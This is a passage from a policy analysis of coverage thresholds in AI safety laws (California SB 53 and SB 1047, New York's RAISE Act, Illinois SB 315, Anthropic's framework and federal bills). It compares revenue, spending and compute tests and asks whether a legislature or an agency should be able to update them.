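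SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and its revenue test used 2025 revenue, so Anthropic was a large developer from the first day. If the law had taken effect a year earlier, Anthropic would probably have been in the lighter tier at most during 2025. In May of that year, it released Claude Opus 4 with precautionary safeguards. Anthropic published its risk assessments voluntarily, and the revenue test would probably not have required it to. It is unclear whether New York's spending test would have, because Anthropic has not published what Claude Opus 4 cost to train.

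### What the cases show about each test

The choice between revenue and spending makes no difference for the established companies in the table. Google, Anthropic and xAI pass both tests, and the developer of V3 fails both because V3 used too little compute. The choice matters for companies like Safe Superintelligence, which can fund training but have little to sell. If the purpose is to find well-resourced developers, the spending test works better for these companies because it identifies them before they have customers.

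The spending test is worse at identifying efficient developers, and falling training costs would have exempted more of them from New York's original act each year. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is not adjusted for inflation, so rising prices and a growing AI market will gradually move more developers into its more heavily regulated tier.

Mistakes also matter less under SB 53. A rich start-up that its revenue test puts in the wrong tier still has the lighter duties, whereas a developer missed by the original RAISE Act's spending test had no duties under the act. Much of this advantage comes from SB 53's lower tier, which a legislature could just as easily combine with a spending test. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have the basic duties, and those that spend heavily would have the rest. Under that design, Safe Superintelligence would have the full duties if it has trained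 a large enough model, but the state would still depend on the company to disclose that it had.

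## Who can change the thresholds later, and what newer proposals use

A legislature that picks the wrong test can correct it later, but it has to pass another bill to do so. An agency with the right powers can do it by regulation, usually faster. The bills' drafters and critics disagreed about which of the two should control the definitions, and the answer changed from one text to the next:

| Text | Who could change the trigger | Limits |
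|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final | A state agency, from 2027 | Compute thresholds only, not the dollar floors |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | The Attorney General, from 2027 | Only well-resourced developers at the frontier |
| RAISE Act as passed | The legislature | None |
| SB 53 as signed | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | None on the legislature |
| RAISE Act as amended | Almost certainly only the legislature | None |

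### SB 1047: an agency that controlled half the trigger

In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting SB 1047's planned Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. In August, Wiener dropped the division and gave the power to the existing Government Operations Agency, whose regulations would have needed approval from a new Board of Frontier Models.

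SB 1047's final text, which AGORA reproduces, let the agency set the compute thresholds for both new and fine-tuned models. If the agency adopted no regulation by January 2027, the original figures stayed in force. On its blog, Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington compared this power to the Commerce Department's discretion over the threshold in President Biden's executive order, and noted that the agency could not change the $100 million cost condition.

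That condition would have limited the agency's power to cover more models. At $2 an hour for an H100, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Suppose smaller models had become dangerous and the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would still have been exempt, because its compute would have cost only about $69 million.

Below $1.44 an hour, the cost condition alone decided coverage, so lowering the compute threshold would have had no effect. The agency could then have changed coverage only by raising the threshold, which would have exempted more models. The guarantee to start-ups therefore kept the state from covering the cheap, dangerous models that Newsom mentioned in his veto message.

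### SB 53's July draft: the Attorney General

The July 8 draft of SB 53 would have delegated much more authority. It defined "large developer" by the 10^26 threshold only until January 1, 2027. After that, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, with the old definition staying in force until the first regulation.

In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the Attorney General could base the thresholds on model capabilities or money instead of compute. The same power applied to the revenue condition that Wiener accepted on July 16, so the Attorney General could have replaced it with a test of research spending and covered a company like Safe Superintelligence, which has plenty of money but few sales.

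The draft limited this power. The Attorney General had to consider similar federal and international thresholds, comments from interested groups, and whether developers could determine their status early, simply and in a way outsiders could check. The new definition also had to apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to promptly send the legislature a report with a proposal, but could not cover those developers without a new law.

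Suppose a start-up with $5 million trained a biology model with 10^24 operations, and the model could help someone design a pathogen. The Attorney General could have warned the legislature about the model but not regulated it. If the developer had been a company that spent $1 billion a year on AI research, the Attorney General could have acted without the legislature.

Under the draft, the Attorney General "may" update the definition from 2027, although the committee's staff wrote that the update was required. The Chamber of Commerce coalition noticed the word "may" and told Wiener that permission to update the definition every year was no different from general permission to update it, since nothing required the Attorney General to look at the evidence every year.

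### The case for flexibility

The bill's sponsors defended the Attorney General's power by saying it applied the Working Group's advice that a law should provide for changing its metrics as well as its numbers. Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve.

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, supports SB 53's limited scope but criticizes its compute threshold. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model developed in January 2027 with about 5 × 10^25 operations could match a 10^26-operation model from September 2025, when Newsom signed the act, but would fall outside the act.

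The threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier. *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, cited a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called this kind of over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

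No single compute figure solves both problems, so the argument for flexibility supports letting someone change the metric itself, as the July draft did. SB 1047's agency could only have raised or lowered the compute figure.

The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition that changes as the technology advances. It cites the EU's AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A relative definition needs less updating, but whether a developer is covered then depends on what its competitors have released, which the developer can't know when it plans a training run.

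### The case for certainty

The Chamber of Commerce coalition made the fullest case against the Attorney General's power. It agreed that the law should adapt but argued that major policy decisions belong to the legislature and that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who must comply. It also warned against giving this authority to bodies without subject expertise.

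The draft would have made the problem worse by letting one office, the Attorney General's, decide who was a large developer, receive those developers' incident reports and sue them for violations. That office would have had some reason to prefer a definition that made its lawsuits easier to win.

The draft told the Attorney General to aim for definitions that developers could apply before training, but it had no exemption for runs already under way when the threshold changed. A company could have begun a run of 6 × 10^25 operations in November 2026, confident that it was below the threshold, and then found in January that the Attorney General had lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25.

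The coalition also objected that the power was too narrow. Because the draft tied new definitions to well-resourced developers, the Attorney General could not act on evidence that smaller ones were dangerous. A genuinely adaptive law, the coalition wrote, "responds to all relevant scientific evidence, not some of it". It suggested two alternatives without fully endorsing either: a yearly review by a legislative committee, and a clause that anticipated future national or international benchmarks for model capabilities.

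The coalition's letter also criticised the compute threshold because it risked becoming obsolete quickly and "requiring the law to change yet again". Removing the Attorney General's power to change the threshold makes that problem worse, since every correction would need a bill. The coalition could hold both views without contradiction if it thought a slow legislature was safer for its members than a quick regulator. But its objection to obsolescence is then weaker, because it had opposed the draft's main remedy.

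The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a compromise that many regulatory laws already use. The legislature sets a threshold definition that roughly determines who is covered, and specialists at an agency issue a more detailed one that specifies how to measure it and that the agency can update. SB 1047 instead gave the agency control of the threshold measured in computing operations and left the dollar threshold to the legislature.

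### SB 53 as signed: advice to the legislature

By September, Wiener had removed the Attorney General's power to update the thresholds. The committee's analysis that month listed the change among the concessions to opponents. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the legislature must adopt any update itself.

The Department of Technology now has to review three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The text on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives each one its own aim:

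- "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development.
- "Frontier developer" should apply to developers who are themselves at the frontier.
- "Large frontier developer" should apply to frontier developers that are well resourced.

The department weighs much the same factors that the Attorney General would have, but if a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, it must also align its recommendations with that definition as far as the act's purposes allow. According to the committee's staff, the department may also recommend replacing compute or revenue criteria with capability criteria.

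The July draft would have required the Attorney General to tell the legislature promptly if smaller developers became dangerous. The department's instructions include no equivalent duty. The department only has to recommend definitions that fit developers at the frontier, so a warning about a small biology company would be outside its main task. The legislature kept a finding that such companies may one day need another law, but it didn't specifically assign anyone to say when.

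Advice also takes longer to have an effect. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes a bill that year, the change would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028. By then, the leading models' training compute would have quadrupled, at the Working Group's estimate of fourfold growth a year. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

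### The first review

The department had not published its first recommendations by early August 2026, almost five months before the deadline. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing at that time. The register lists the report as due every year, with no end date.

The department invited public comment on each of the three definitions through a form and planned information sessions on how to use the form. It said it would review only comments submitted through the form before June 1, 2026, and that it might publish them with the commenters' names.

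The most detailed alternatives to the California formula appeared just after that deadline. Anthropic published its new framework in June, and members of Congress published a bill with its own definitions in July. The department can still consider both, but they came too late for anyone to use them in comments on SB 53's definitions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act had no way to update its thresholds without a new law, and the California committee listed this as a difference from SB 53. The amended act also sets its thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million, in the statute. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can increase what covered developers must do.

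The Institute for Law & AI explains that, under federal law, a regulation can clarify a definition in a statute but generally cannot override it. The same principle very likely applies in New York. The office could probably decide whether work repeated after a training run crashes and restarts counts twice, but it could not expand coverage by lowering the revenue threshold to $300 million.

Illinois also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. This extends the uniformity that Hochul praised but makes the figure harder to correct. If California's legislature accepted a recommendation to replace revenue with research spending, New York and Illinois would keep the revenue test until they passed their own bills.

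### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Anthropic had supported SB 53 with its $500 million threshold, after suggesting a lower revenue figure in 2025. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different formula, written mainly for the federal government. A developer would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train.
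- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of California's and matches the EU's. Anthropic bases its thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It says the compute needed may fall further, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

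The financial test corrects two of the problems with company-wide revenue. A company can meet the test through spending instead of revenue, so a rich laboratory without customers can't avoid coverage. The only revenue that counts is from AI, so a bank or retailer isn't covered just because it is large.

Five invented companies show how the proposal compares with SB 53:

| Company | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
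|---|---|---|
| Largest model 5 × 10^25 operations, AI revenue of $2 billion | No duties | Covered |
| Largest model 2 × 10^26, no revenue, AI research spending of $1.5 billion | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Largest model 2 × 10^26, AI revenue of $300 million, AI research spending of $400 million | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| Bank with revenue of $20 billion, none from AI, that trained a 2 × 10^26 model for $250 million | Full duties | Not covered |
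| Largest model 3.3 × 10^24, the size of DeepSeek's V3, AI revenue of $2 billion | No duties | Not covered |

The main weakness of Anthropic's proposal is its single tier. A developer that trains a frontier model on a moderate budget would have no duties at all, whereas SB 53 at least requires it to report critical incidents. This gap matters more because the proposal's duties are heavier than SB 53's. Covered developers would have to hire independent evaluators, and Anthropic sets out options for blocking dangerous releases. A second tier with SB 53's lighter duties would solve the problem and is compatible with Anthropic's reasoning.

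AI revenue is also harder to verify than total revenue. Suppose a software company earns $3 billion a year from subscriptions that include an AI assistant, has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and spends $400 million on AI research. The company is exempt if it attributes 15% of its sales to the assistant, which makes its AI revenue $450 million, but covered if it attributes 20%, which makes it $600 million. The scope provisions include no method for dividing the revenue and do not mention affiliates.

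Anthropic wants a government agency to review the coverage criteria for updates at least once a year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against "overbroad discretion". This approach is closer to SB 53's July draft than to the signed act. Anthropic would be covered under its own proposal on almost any plausible figures, so the lower compute threshold would not directly burden it but would extend the rules to some of its smaller competitors.

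### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, starts from the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. It appears to be H.R. 9925, which combines revenue with spending on AI development. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as a cut-down version of June's Great American AI Act, with three categories of developer instead of two. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish transparency reports and report incidents. Licensed outside assessors examine the safety frameworks of the top category, "very large frontier developers".

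A third tier lets Congress keep light duties for small frontier developers and reserve audits for the biggest. California's legislature dropped audits rather than impose them on every large developer.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines spending broadly. The bill counts amounts attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, however the company treats them in its accounts. Failed experiments, which New York's original "final training run" left out, would therefore count, as would safety testing. A company just below the threshold could cross it by spending more on evaluations, though the sums are probably too small for this to happen often.

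Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper in favour of regulating companies, used narrower wording in his own draft of a national statute. The draft counts spending, including on staff and data, that accounting rules recognise and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research, but it excludes general overhead. If a company spends $500 million on a computing centre and uses 40% of it for frontier research, $200 million would arguably count under the FRONTIER Act and none under Ball's draft. The draft also treats a 25% voting stake as control, so a large minority investor could become an affiliate.

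The FRONTIER Act lets an agency raise the thresholds but not lower them. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Under Secretary who administers the act may increase the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, after public notice and comment. The stated aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Raising the thresholds can remove ordinary models from the act as computing gets cheaper, but it cannot bring in efficient models that become dangerous below 10^26 operations. Congress would have to pass another law to cover those.

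The bill would also override state law on three specific functions, which could make parts of the California and New York definitions irrelevant. Where SB 53 still applied, California's Department of Technology would have to take the federal definitions into account in its next recommendations.
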